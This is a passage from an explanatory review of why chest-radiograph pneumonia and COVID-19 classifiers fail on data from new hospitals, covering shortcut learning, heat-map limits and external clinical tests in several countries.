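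COVID-19 is hard to see on some radiographs, so a perfect AUC on the outside sets is unrealistic. But the last network in the table reached 0.77 to 0.83 on the same images, so a network can do much better than 0.57 on them.

That network had an advantage because its starting weights came from a team that had trained on more than 3,000 private COVID-19 images. The DenseNet-121 pretrained only on ImageNet and public NIH radiographs is a fairer comparison. It outperformed the ImageNet version by 0.17 to 0.20 on both hospital sets but had the worst internal score. A developer who looked only at the internal test would have rejected it and chosen DarkCovidNet. Haynes and colleagues judge stability by how little the AUC varies between test sets, so a network that is mediocre on all of them does well on that measure.

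### From adults to children

Training on more images and cropping them to the lungs does not prevent large drops. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues, in *Uncovering the effects of model initialization on deep model generalization*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 on 18,680 RSNA radiographs to separate normal from abnormal ones. They cropped every image to the lungs, which removes most of the extra anatomy that may have confused the network of Xin and colleagues. The threshold came from RSNA validation images and stayed the same throughout. The specificities below follow from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy:

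| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (internal) | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| Adults, Indiana | 58% | 85% | 72% |
| Ages 11 to 17 | 86% | 57% | 71% |
| Ages 2 to 10 | 75% | 50% | 62% |
| Under 2 | 88% | 22% | 55% |

No single correction to the threshold would suit both the adults in Indiana and the youngest children. It was too high for the adults, where the network missed four in ten abnormal radiographs, and too low for the children, where it flagged nearly eight in ten normal ones.

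For children under two, the network had also lost most of its ability to rank abnormal images above normal ones. Rajaraman and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.47 for this age group. Guessing would score 0.37, the share of images that were abnormal.

The results get worse as the children get younger, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the hospital. About 98% of the images of 11- to 17-year-olds came from the NIH, which also supplied the RSNA training images, and some may show patients who are also in the training set. Over 99% of the images of children under two came from Vietnam.

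### Reports of better transfer

Some networks trained on small collections do much better elsewhere. In *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray*, Qin, Hu and Jing (2026) fine-tuned nine ImageNet-pretrained networks on a collection of 662 radiographs from Shenzhen, China, holding out a fifth for internal testing. They then tested the networks on 138 radiographs from the Montgomery collection in the United States. The best single network, VGG19, had an AUC of 0.853, and a weighted average of all nine had 0.880.

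The default threshold of 0.5 also transferred reasonably well. At that threshold, the weighted average had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 0.861, compared with 0.59 for flagging every patient.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Qin and colleagues chose the best of the nine networks by its results on the Montgomery images. They also say in one passage that the weights for the average depend on each network's AUC in the internal test, and in another that they depend on its AUC on the Montgomery images. If the second is right, the average used the Montgomery labels. The Montgomery set has only 58 tuberculosis cases and 80 normal ones, so each AUC also has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.07 either way. Even at the lower end of that range, the networks ranked outside patients far better than the ResNet-50 of Xin and colleagues did.

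Tuberculosis may be easier to recognise on a radiograph than childhood pneumonia, so this result does not show that a pneumonia network would transfer as well. The COVID-19 network of Zhang and colleagues also transferred well, but it had two advantages that are rare in small pneumonia studies: it was first trained on a large collection of radiographs, and its developers took patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals and the same months.

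## Why do they fail on new data?

If the pneumonia images in a dataset differ from the normal ones in some way unrelated to the lungs, such as the X-ray machine or the patients' ages, a network can learn this difference instead of the signs of disease. It then fails on images that lack the difference. Few small pneumonia datasets match the two groups of patients by hospital and month to reduce this risk, as Zhang and colleagues did.

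### How training rewards shortcuts

A shortcut can lower the training loss just as well as a sign of disease, and often faster.

Take an invented set of 100 training images, half of them with pneumonia. An opacity is visible in 40 of the pneumonia images and, as a harmless shadow, in 5 of the normal ones. A metal marker appears in all 50 pneumonia images and in no normal one, because only the ward with the sickest children uses it. Suppose the classifier has one weight for each feature, and each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to

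Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of image i (1 for pneumonia), pᵢ is the classifier's probability and xᵢ is the feature. If every probability starts at 0.5, the sum is 40 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 17.5 for the opacity and 50 × 0.5 = 25 for the marker. The marker's weight grows faster from the first step, and its lead widens because the marker is never wrong. As the probabilities approach the labels, the terms yᵢ − pᵢ shrink towards zero, and learning about opacities nearly stops. At a hospital without the marker, the classifier may clear a child with an obvious consolidation.

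In a small dataset, some features also match the label by coincidence. Suppose a backbone computes 2,048 features, each present or absent at random, regardless of whether the patient has pneumonia. With 20 training images, about 12 of these features would match the label in at least 16 images. With 200 images, almost certainly none would match in 80% of them. Adding images therefore removes coincidences, but it doesn't remove systematic differences.

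Hospital routine creates many systematic differences between X-rays of patients with and without a disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pneumothorax, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax, then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so a network can treat traces of that machine as evidence of pneumonia. In the Guangzhou training pool, file properties alone predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly.

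Networks can also fail on new data without having used a shortcut, so a drop in performance is not enough to show that they used one. A real sign of pneumonia may look different on images from another machine, or the new images may show something that was absent from the training images. Xin and colleagues, for example, suggest that their network may have mistaken the skull and abdominal organs for opacities.

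### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and the labelling program there marked pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

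The researchers fine-tuned DenseNet-121 from ImageNet weights on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They kept all of a patient's images in one part of the split and used Indiana only for external testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
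| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On either hospital's images alone, the pooled network did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital. Its overall AUC of 0.931 looks like a large improvement only because it includes comparisons between images from different hospitals. A program that ignored the pictures and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861.

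The combined AUC is the share of pairs, each with one image with pneumonia and one without, that are ranked correctly. Judging by the hospitals' pneumonia rates, nearly three quarters of these pairs match a Mount Sinai pneumonia case with an NIH image without pneumonia, and that program ranks all of them correctly. The published AUCs imply that the pooled network also ranked at least about 98% of them correctly. When both images came from the same hospital, it ranked only 73% of pairs correctly at the NIH and 81% at Mount Sinai.

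On the Indiana images, the pooled network's AUC fell to 0.815, and its specificity fell much more. At thresholds that detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly classified as negative 71% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test set but only 23% of those from Indiana. The researchers set a new threshold for each test set, so a badly transferred threshold cannot explain the drop in specificity.

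The pooled network still had a higher AUC in Indiana than either single-hospital network. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the difference could be due to chance, but pooling may have helped somewhat. Pooling had a much larger effect on the internal score.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the radiograph. It was right for 99.95% of test images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. It divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

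The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 portable test radiographs from Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network could therefore improve its pneumonia predictions by recognising the machine.

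### Changing the link between hospital and disease

A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use it to predict pneumonia. To find out, Zech and colleagues created five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from ranking by hospital alone | Internal AUC | External AUC, Indiana |
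|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

(The second column follows from the pneumonia rates.)

This is good evidence that the link between hospital and disease caused the higher internal scores, because the researchers controlled the link. They kept the number of patients and the overall pneumonia rate the same, and gave men and women equal rates. The internal AUC rose as the link became stronger, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so pneumonia being easier to see on Mount Sinai's images cannot alone explain the rise. When the link was absent, the internal and external results were almost equal.

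The evidence that the link made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. The lowest external AUC, 0.641, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps widely with the interval for the balanced cohort. The experiment also cannot show which clue the networks used, because the hospitals differ in machines, markers and patients' ages.

The pooled network in the main experiment trained on roughly 108,000 radiographs, about 20 times as many as in the Guangzhou training pool. A large dataset therefore offers no protection if source and disease are linked throughout it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, and that the problem is not limited to particular network designs.

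### Pneumonia from one source, normal images from another

At Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital where an X-ray was taken partly predicted the diagnosis. When developers take all their pneumonia images from one collection and all their normal images from another, the image's source predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, call the resulting distortion a batch effect. To demonstrate it, they combined 3,883 pneumonia images of children from Guangzhou with 8,851 normal images of adults from RSNA.

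One network had an F1 score of 98.7% in its internal test but correctly classified only 3.86% of normal radiographs from Guangzhou children. If the researchers used all 1,349 normal images from the Guangzhou dataset's original training set, the network misclassified about 1,297 of them as pneumonia. It had learned to separate children from adults, or one collection from the other, and the internal test could not reveal this.

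Some developers have made the same mistake unintentionally. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a study by Narin and colleagues that combined 50 COVID-19 images from a public collection with 50 healthy images from the Guangzhou dataset and reported 98% accuracy. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020), a broader review, examined 61 papers on COVID-19 models for radiographs and CT scans. It found that none of the models had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

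In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the usual approach by training an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites, plus a large set of NIH images without COVID-19. When they tested the network on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance.

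They then trained networks on a better-matched dataset, in which the images with and without COVID-19 all came from the Valencia region. These networks also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. The two groups of images still differed, because those without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while those with COVID-19 came from several hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. It was similar in a smaller network trained from random weights and in a linear classifier on a frozen ImageNet backbone, so it was not limited to complex networks, which might be more prone to shortcuts. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only images on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients may have had nothing visible on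 their radiographs.

### Predictions without the lungs

A network that can still predict the label when the lungs are hidden must be using something else. Maguolo and Nanni covered most of the lungs in each radiograph with a central black square, then fine-tuned AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise which of four collections the image came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. For pairs that included the Guangzhou dataset, it was at least 0.97, even after they had cropped the images and evened out their contrast.

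This experiment shows how much information about an image's source lies outside the lungs, but not that pneumonia networks use it. Maguolo and Nanni also trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from others, again with the lungs hidden, and tested it with non-COVID-19 images from a collection not used in training. The AUC was 0.62 to 0.68 when that collection was NIH or CheXpert. With the Guangzhou images, which show healthy children and children with pneumonia, it was 0.36 to 0.42. This is worse than guessing, meaning the network tended to give these images higher COVID-19 scores than the real cases.

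Sourget et al. predicted the disease itself, using 93,203 PadChest images and an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121. They trained only the last block and the classifier. They trained some networks on whole images, some on images with the lungs blacked out, and some on the lungs alone. In one version, they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs, which removed most of the chest and hid the outline of the lungs.

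Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangle over the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60, so the borders of the image must have contained further clues. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

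These clues helped little at another hospital. On whole NIH images, the networks trained without the rectangle had an AUC of 0.52 for pneumonia, compared with 0.62 for those trained on whole images.

Training on the lungs alone did not solve the problem. Networks trained this way reached only 0.55 on NIH images, compared with 0.59 for networks trained on the whole rectangle. The lung-only networks may have done badly partly because they had not been trained on complete images.

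Lung masks are also inaccurate. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) compared standard masks with CT scans and found that the masks missed about 27% of the lungs, most noticeably the part behind the heart. Removing the lungs along a standard outline can therefore leave some lung tissue in the image. The rectangle reduces this problem, so the results with it are more convincing than those with the exact outline.

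According to Sourget et al., Haynes and colleagues found that COVID-19 networks could often tell healthy from unhealthy images with the lungs removed, especially networks that had not been pretrained on a related task. Networks that start from ImageNet weights would be in this group.

### Do heat maps reveal shortcuts?

Many pneumonia papers include heat maps, which colour the parts of a radiograph that contributed most to the network's answer. A common type is the class activation map, which uses a ResNet-50's features before the network averages them over its 7 × 7 grid of positions. The map's value at row i and column j is

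M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

where A_k(i, j) is the strength of feature k at that position and w_k is the weight the classifier gives to the feature for pneumonia. The average of M over the 49 positions is the network's raw score for pneumonia, apart from a constant. The map therefore divides the score among the positions. Software then stretches the grid over the radiograph, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard input image.

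Grad-CAM, a more general version, replaces w_k with a measure of how much the score would change if feature k became slightly stronger. It then sets negative values to zero, so its maps leave out evidence against a diagnosis.

For each network, Roy Choudhury made Grad-CAM maps for up to four examples of each type of correct and incorrect prediction. The maps of correctly detected pneumonia highlighted opacities in the lungs. Roy Choudhury concludes that the networks use medically meaningful patterns instead of shortcuts, but calls Grad-CAM explanations approximate.

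Xin and colleagues' results show why that conclusion is too strong. Their network's maps also highlighted consolidations and other plausible areas on Guangzhou images. But on the American children's radiographs, the maps highlighted the skull, the upper part of the space between the lungs, and the abdomen, and the network ranked the images hardly better than chance. The Guangzhou maps alone gave no sign of this failure. Roy Choudhury did not test any network on images from another hospital.

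Vangala and colleagues used SHAP maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's answer, to calculate the share of the total contribution that fell outside the body. This share averaged 17.0% for radiographs the network classified as normal and 34.5% for those it classified as pneumonia, although the network's average confidence in the pneumonia classifications was 0.997.

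A third of the evidence for pneumonia seems to come from outside the patient, but the figure is hard to interpret. Vangala and colleagues defined the body as the largest bright area in the image. Healthy lungs are dark, so parts of them may have counted as outside. They also do not report how much of each image fell outside the body by this definition. If about a third did, evidence spread evenly over the image would give the same figure. They do not treat the figure as proof of a shortcut.

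Even an accurate map shows only where the network found its evidence, not what the evidence was. Sourget et al. give an example from eye photographs. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow at its centre. The maps correctly highlighted the disc. But when the researchers cut out the discs and enlarged the cut-out area in only one group of images, the AUC of a network trained on such cut-outs rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

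Radiographs have the same problem, because the machine and image processing leave traces in the lung area too. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an NIH image. A network that relied on such traces could produce a map centred on the lungs. Sourget et al. add that each map explains only one image, so it may not reveal a pattern that affects a whole collection, such as scanner noise.

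*COVID-Net* (2020), which introduced one of the best-known COVID-19 networks, included a check of this kind. The network's developers looked at several examples and concluded that it relied mainly on the lungs. But DeGrave and colleagues list it among the models whose COVID-19 images came from different sources than their other images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that sharpness and contrast differed between the COVID-19 images and the others in COVIDx, the dataset built for COVID-Net, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. COVID-Net could have used sharpness or contrast even if the maps highlighted the lungs, though these findings do not prove that it did.

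Heat maps are more useful for identifying irrelevant features that a network may be relying on. Maleki and colleagues' map of a healthy child's X-ray highlighted the child's anatomy and position instead of the lungs, which is consistent with the network having learned to separate children from adults. DeGrave and colleagues' maps often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

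DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on these features by editing the radiographs. When they swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The figures come from a few example images, but they show directly that the network responded to these features.

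Such edits can also expose shortcuts that an external test would not reveal. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patients' positions in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on it could retain some of its performance at the new hospitals without recognising the disease.

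## What happens when the models meet hospital patients?

Networks trained on a few thousand radiographs have performed very differently on hospital patients. One trained on the Guangzhou dataset missed half of the pneumonia cases among children in Nigeria, while one trained on public images of adults did almost as well at a hospital in Kuwait as in its internal test. Both teams chose test patients in ways that made the task easier than it would be in a clinic.

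### How a clinic differs from a benchmark

Pneumonia appears on 73% of the Guangzhou images. In a hospital, the share depends on which patients doctors send for an X-ray. Guidelines summarised in *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* advise against routine X-rays for children who are well enough to go home. They recommend an X-ray for children who have low oxygen or serious trouble breathing, need admission, have not responded to treatment or may have complications.

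Even when children have clear symptoms, most of their X-rays may show no pneumonia. *Study protocol and design for the assessment of paediatric pneumonia* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of chest X-rays from children under five in Bangladesh who had fast breathing along with a cough or difficulty breathing. A clinician who read about 8,000 of the X-rays found pneumonia by the WHO standard on 29% and none on 60%, and could not interpret the other 11%. The WHO standard counts only consolidation or fluid around the lung, so some of the 60% may have had fainter signs.

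The Bangladeshi images range from well-aligned views of the lungs to off-centre views of a child's whole body. The Guangzhou curators removed unreadable scans, but a clinic cannot choose its images that way, and an ordinary classifier scores unreadable images just as it scores readable ones.

Many hospital patients also have other diseases that resemble pneumonia on a radiograph, such as a collapsed part of the lung or fluid from heart failure. The Guangzhou dataset has no such class, so its specificity describes only children with normal radiographs. If a share q of the patients without pneumonia have another chest disease, the specificity in the clinic is

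specificity = (1 − q) s_n + q s_o

where s_n is the specificity for patients with normal radiographs and s_o the specificity for those with other diseases. Suppose a network clears 95% of the first group but only 50% of the second (invented figures). If a third of the patients without pneumonia have another disease, its specificity is 80%.

Antibiotics help against bacterial pneumonia but not viral pneumonia, and X-rays cannot reliably distinguish the two. Even when a model correctly detects pneumonia, doctors often still have to decide whom to treat and with what.

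### The same network among 1,000 children

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on how common the disease is:

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π))

where π is the share of patients who have pneumonia. Suppose 1,000 children come for a radiograph and 100 of them have pneumonia. Two pairs of figures from earlier sections would give these results:

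| Source of the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, official test split | 99.6% | 62.6% | about 337 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, random split of the training pool | 99.5% | 99.3% | about 7 | 94% |

Both pairs of figures come from the same benchmark dataset, not from clinical use. Even on the same data, a doctor could act on most alarms from the second network but few from the first.

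The first network looks much better on its own test set, where 82% of the images it flags as pneumonia are correctly flagged. But 62.5% of the images in that set show pneumonia. If the share were 29%, as found in Bangladesh, 52% of the flagged images would be correct.

Among the 1,000 children, the first network would classify about 563 as not having pneumonia, and on average fewer than one of them would have it. The network could therefore help rule out pneumonia despite its false alarms, but only if its sensitivity stayed that high in the clinic.

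### A Guangzhou network in Nigeria

Sensitivity did not stay high in the most direct test so far. In *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) trained an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-19 on the original Guangzhou training set, first with a frozen backbone and then with its last seven layers fine-tuned. They tested both versions on 190 radiographs of children aged three months to five years from a teaching hospital and a private imaging centre in Ibadan. A consultant radiologist and a chief resident agreed on the labels.

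| Backbone | AUC, official test split | AUC, Ibadan | Sensitivity, Ibadan | Specificity, Ibadan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.93 | 0.65 | 48% | 69% |
| Last layers fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.57 | 24% | 83% |

On the official test split, both versions found at least 97% of the pneumonia cases. These results are probably a little too high, because the researchers also used that split to choose the networks' settings.

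If the frozen network performed the same way among the 1,000 children, it would find 48 of the 100 cases and raise about 281 false alarms. Only 15% of the children it flagged would have pneumonia, compared with 10% of children picked at random.

Xin and colleagues' network, also trained on Guangzhou images, made the opposite error and flagged nearly every American child as having pneumonia. A hospital that installed a Guangzhou-trained network therefore could not assume that it would tend to produce false alarms rather than miss cases.

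The comparison is also relevant to whether to freeze the backbone, because few external tests have used so little training data. The frozen version did better, as expected from Kumar and colleagues' argument about distorted features. But the study is too small to settle the question, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Using the same formula as for Xin and colleagues' result, they are about 0.57 to 0.73 for the frozen version and 0.49 to 0.65 for the fine-tuned one.

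Togunwa and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment between rich and poor countries caused the drop. However, they describe the training images as American, when the images came from Guangzhou. The network transferred badly from one Chinese hospital to two Nigerian sites, but this provides little evidence about the effect of national income.

The researchers also made the test easier than ordinary practice by leaving out children with complications of pneumonia or with other respiratory diseases. That left only children with clear pneumonia or a normal radiograph.

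### A better result in Kuwait

In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller drop. They trained a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights on 7,276 public images of adults to distinguish normal radiographs, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. Its accuracy was 96.8% on 847 public images and 93.7% on 320 radiographs from Adan Hospital and nearby clinics in Kuwait. In the Kuwaiti set, it classified 5 of the 148 pneumonia cases of either kind as normal, and 8 of the 172 normal radiographs as pneumonia.

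The researchers selected those 320 radiographs from about 1,000. They excluded uncertain diagnoses, mixed infections and badly blurred or obscured images. Patients in the normal group had a clear radiology report and no recorded lung disease for at least a week afterwards. The test therefore cannot show how the network would handle heart failure, a lung tumour or an unclear case.

It is also unclear where most of the viral pneumonia images used for training came from. The researchers excluded children, but the viral pneumonia images in one of their four public collections, the COVID-19 Radiography Database, appear to show children from Guangzhou. Two others, the NIH and RSNA collections, have no labels showing whether pneumonia was viral.

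The published calibration figures conflict with the network's errors. Masoomi and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0017 for the "normal" class in Kuwait. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The network classified 8 normal radiographs as abnormal, so each had a predicted probability of being normal of at most 0.5 and adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared differences. It also classified 5 abnormal radiographs as normal, and each of those adds at least 0.11, because the winning class among three has a probability of at least a third. The score therefore cannot be below about 0.008. The accuracy could still be correct, but this leaves no good evidence that doctors could trust the probabilities.

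### COVID-19 models in hospitals

Few of the many COVID-19 models from 2020 were tested convincingly. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from radiographs and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed a first screening and 62 passed a quality check. As mentioned earlier, they judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

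In the preprint of their review, Roberts and colleagues excluded 215 deep-learning papers at the quality check, 132 of which did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen the final model. Of the 61 studies that passed, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The review is now old, and its conclusions do not apply to later models.

A test at a hospital in Leeds, England, shows how misleading the public data could be. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, trained three well-known designs on about 12,000 images from COVIDx, the public collection behind COVID-Net. The networks had to separate COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. The researchers tested them on COVIDx, on a mixture of two other public collections and on 1,369 radiographs from the hospital. These are the accuracies:

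| Network | COVIDx (internal) | Other public collections | Leeds hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |

COVID-19 accounted for 611 of the Leeds radiographs, so labelling every image "COVID-19" would also have given an accuracy of 45%. DarkCovidNet did learn something, because its average sensitivity over the three classes was 46%, compared with 33% for giving every image the same label. CoroNet's average was only 30%.

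Differences in case mix probably explain part of the drop. The normal class in COVIDx came from radiographs with no abnormality, and its compilers left out abnormal images that showed no sign of pneumonia. In the other public collections, the group without pneumonia included patients with many other lung diseases. The networks trained on COVIDx may also have relied on shortcuts, since the dataset's images came from several sources.

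The pneumonia class included 4,305 images from the RSNA collection, but only 264 of these had a pneumonia label in the original NIH data. Harkness and colleagues go too far in treating the rest as mislabelled, since the NIH labels were automatic, while radiologists had marked the opacities on the RSNA images. But an opacity can also come from a mass or fluid, so the class was certainly broader than pneumonia.

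### A different X-ray machine

A network can fail at a nearby hospital even when the researchers define the disease in the same way. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a pretrained VGG16 on 300 radiographs from one Fujifilm model of X-ray machine at a hospital in Santander, Spain. Half showed COVID-19 and half showed no disease. They then tested it on sets of 94 radiographs from that hospital and from another in the same region:

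| Test radiographs from the second hospital | Fall in AUC from the internal test |
|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| General Electric machine | 0.335 |

On the General Electric images, the network did no better than guessing.

The researchers attribute this mainly to the machine's response function, the rule that turns the amount of radiation reaching the detector into a pixel value. For a beam that passes through a thickness x of uniform tissue, the radiation that comes out is

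I = I₀ e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the radiation that went in and μ measures how strongly the tissue absorbs it. The General Electric machine has a linear response, so its pixel values follow I. The other two have a logarithmic response and follow ln I = ln I₀ − μx, which falls by the same amount for every extra centimetre of tissue. On a linear scale, an extra centimetre makes a large difference where much radiation gets through and a small one where little does. The same opacity can therefore have a different contrast with its surroundings.

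The experiment cannot prove that the response function was to blame, because the General Electric machine also processes its images differently. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain too, because the researchers tested one network on small sets. But when they grouped the test images by the network's features, the groups matched the make of machine, not the disease, even when they kept only the centre of each image. A hospital could therefore lose much of a network's accuracy by replacing a machine, even if its patients stayed the same.

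### A large network and a stronger diagnosis

More training images would not remove every obstacle. For *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) assembled 700,555 radiographs from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the NIH. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B4 on 85% of them, and it achieved an AUC of 0.985 on a held-out part of the collection.

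They then ran it on stored radiographs from two prospective studies of adults with suspected pneumonia. One had enrolled 200 hospital patients over 65 in Geneva, with a median age of 84. The other supplied 230 patients from four emergency departments in Paris. Every patient had also had a CT scan soon after arriving. A panel of experts decided afterwards who had really had pneumonia, using all the images, the laboratory results, the symptoms and the later course of the illness. These are the AUCs against the panel's diagnosis:

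| Reader | Geneva | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians, radiograph | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Senior radiologists, radiograph | 0.782 and 0.726 | 0.717 |
| Network, radiograph | 0.738 | 0.735 |
| Radiologists, CT | 0.820 | 0.919 |

The network did about as well as the senior radiologists and better than the emergency physicians, even though the physicians knew the patients' symptoms.

Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated such networks by comparing them with radiologists' readings instead of a full diagnosis. That probably explains some of the fall from 0.985, but the patients were also different. They came from new hospitals, about 60% of the radiographs showed bedridden patients, and about half of the Geneva patients had chronic heart failure. The internal score may also have been too high, since other teams' networks reached AUCs of only about 0.75 to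 0.8 for pneumonia on similar collections. The paper describes the split by number of images, and many patients in these collections have several, so images of the same patient may have been in both the training and test sets.

The radiologists' results are better evidence that the radiographs themselves limit diagnosis. The radiologists scored about the same as the network on the same images, while CT scans of the same patients usually led to better diagnoses. The panel had seen the CT scans, which may exaggerate CT's advantage, and in Geneva the difference between CT and the network could have been due to chance. In Paris, however, CT led to much better diagnoses than the network did.

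The network's sensitivity of 72–74% is also close to the 71% that a perfect reader would have reached in the emergency-department study described earlier, where some cases of pneumonia were not visible on the X-ray. A network can exceed that 71% by flagging some patients for the wrong reason, but it will then raise more false alarms.

The training labels may be a second limit on performance. They came from radiologists' reports, and the network performed roughly as well as radiologists. Hofmeister and colleagues could not test whether better labels would improve it further, because they had no large training set with diagnoses as thorough as the panel's. The Guangzhou labels also appear to rest on physicians' readings, so they would set the same kind of limit however many images the dataset held.

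These cohorts contained only adults, so the exact limit for children may differ. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, a study in Mozambique and Spain, found that radiographs had low sensitivity for tuberculosis in children even under ideal conditions. It also concludes that there is probably a limit to how well a program can perform using images alone.

Two thirds of the patients in the Geneva cohort had pneumonia. About 81% of the patients the network flagged had the disease, but so did 44% of those it cleared. In a clinic where pneumonia is common, missed cases are a bigger concern than false alarms, the opposite of the worked example.

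### Tools in use and on trial

No pneumonia tool in routine use appears to be an ImageNet-pretrained network trained on only a few thousand radiographs, so the clinical evidence on such models is indirect. In Ibadan and Kuwait, researchers measured how well networks classified hospital images, but no doctor used the results to treat a patient.

The closest example is CAD4Kids, a program for reading children's radiographs that South African clinicians developed with Dutch engineers. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a large hospital it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% for pneumonia as defined by the WHO standard. Among 1,000 children, 100 of them with pneumonia, it would detect 76 cases and wrongly flag 180 other children, so about 30% of the children it flagged would have pneumonia. Its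 performance varied between groups of patients, including between children who had and had not been exposed to HIV.

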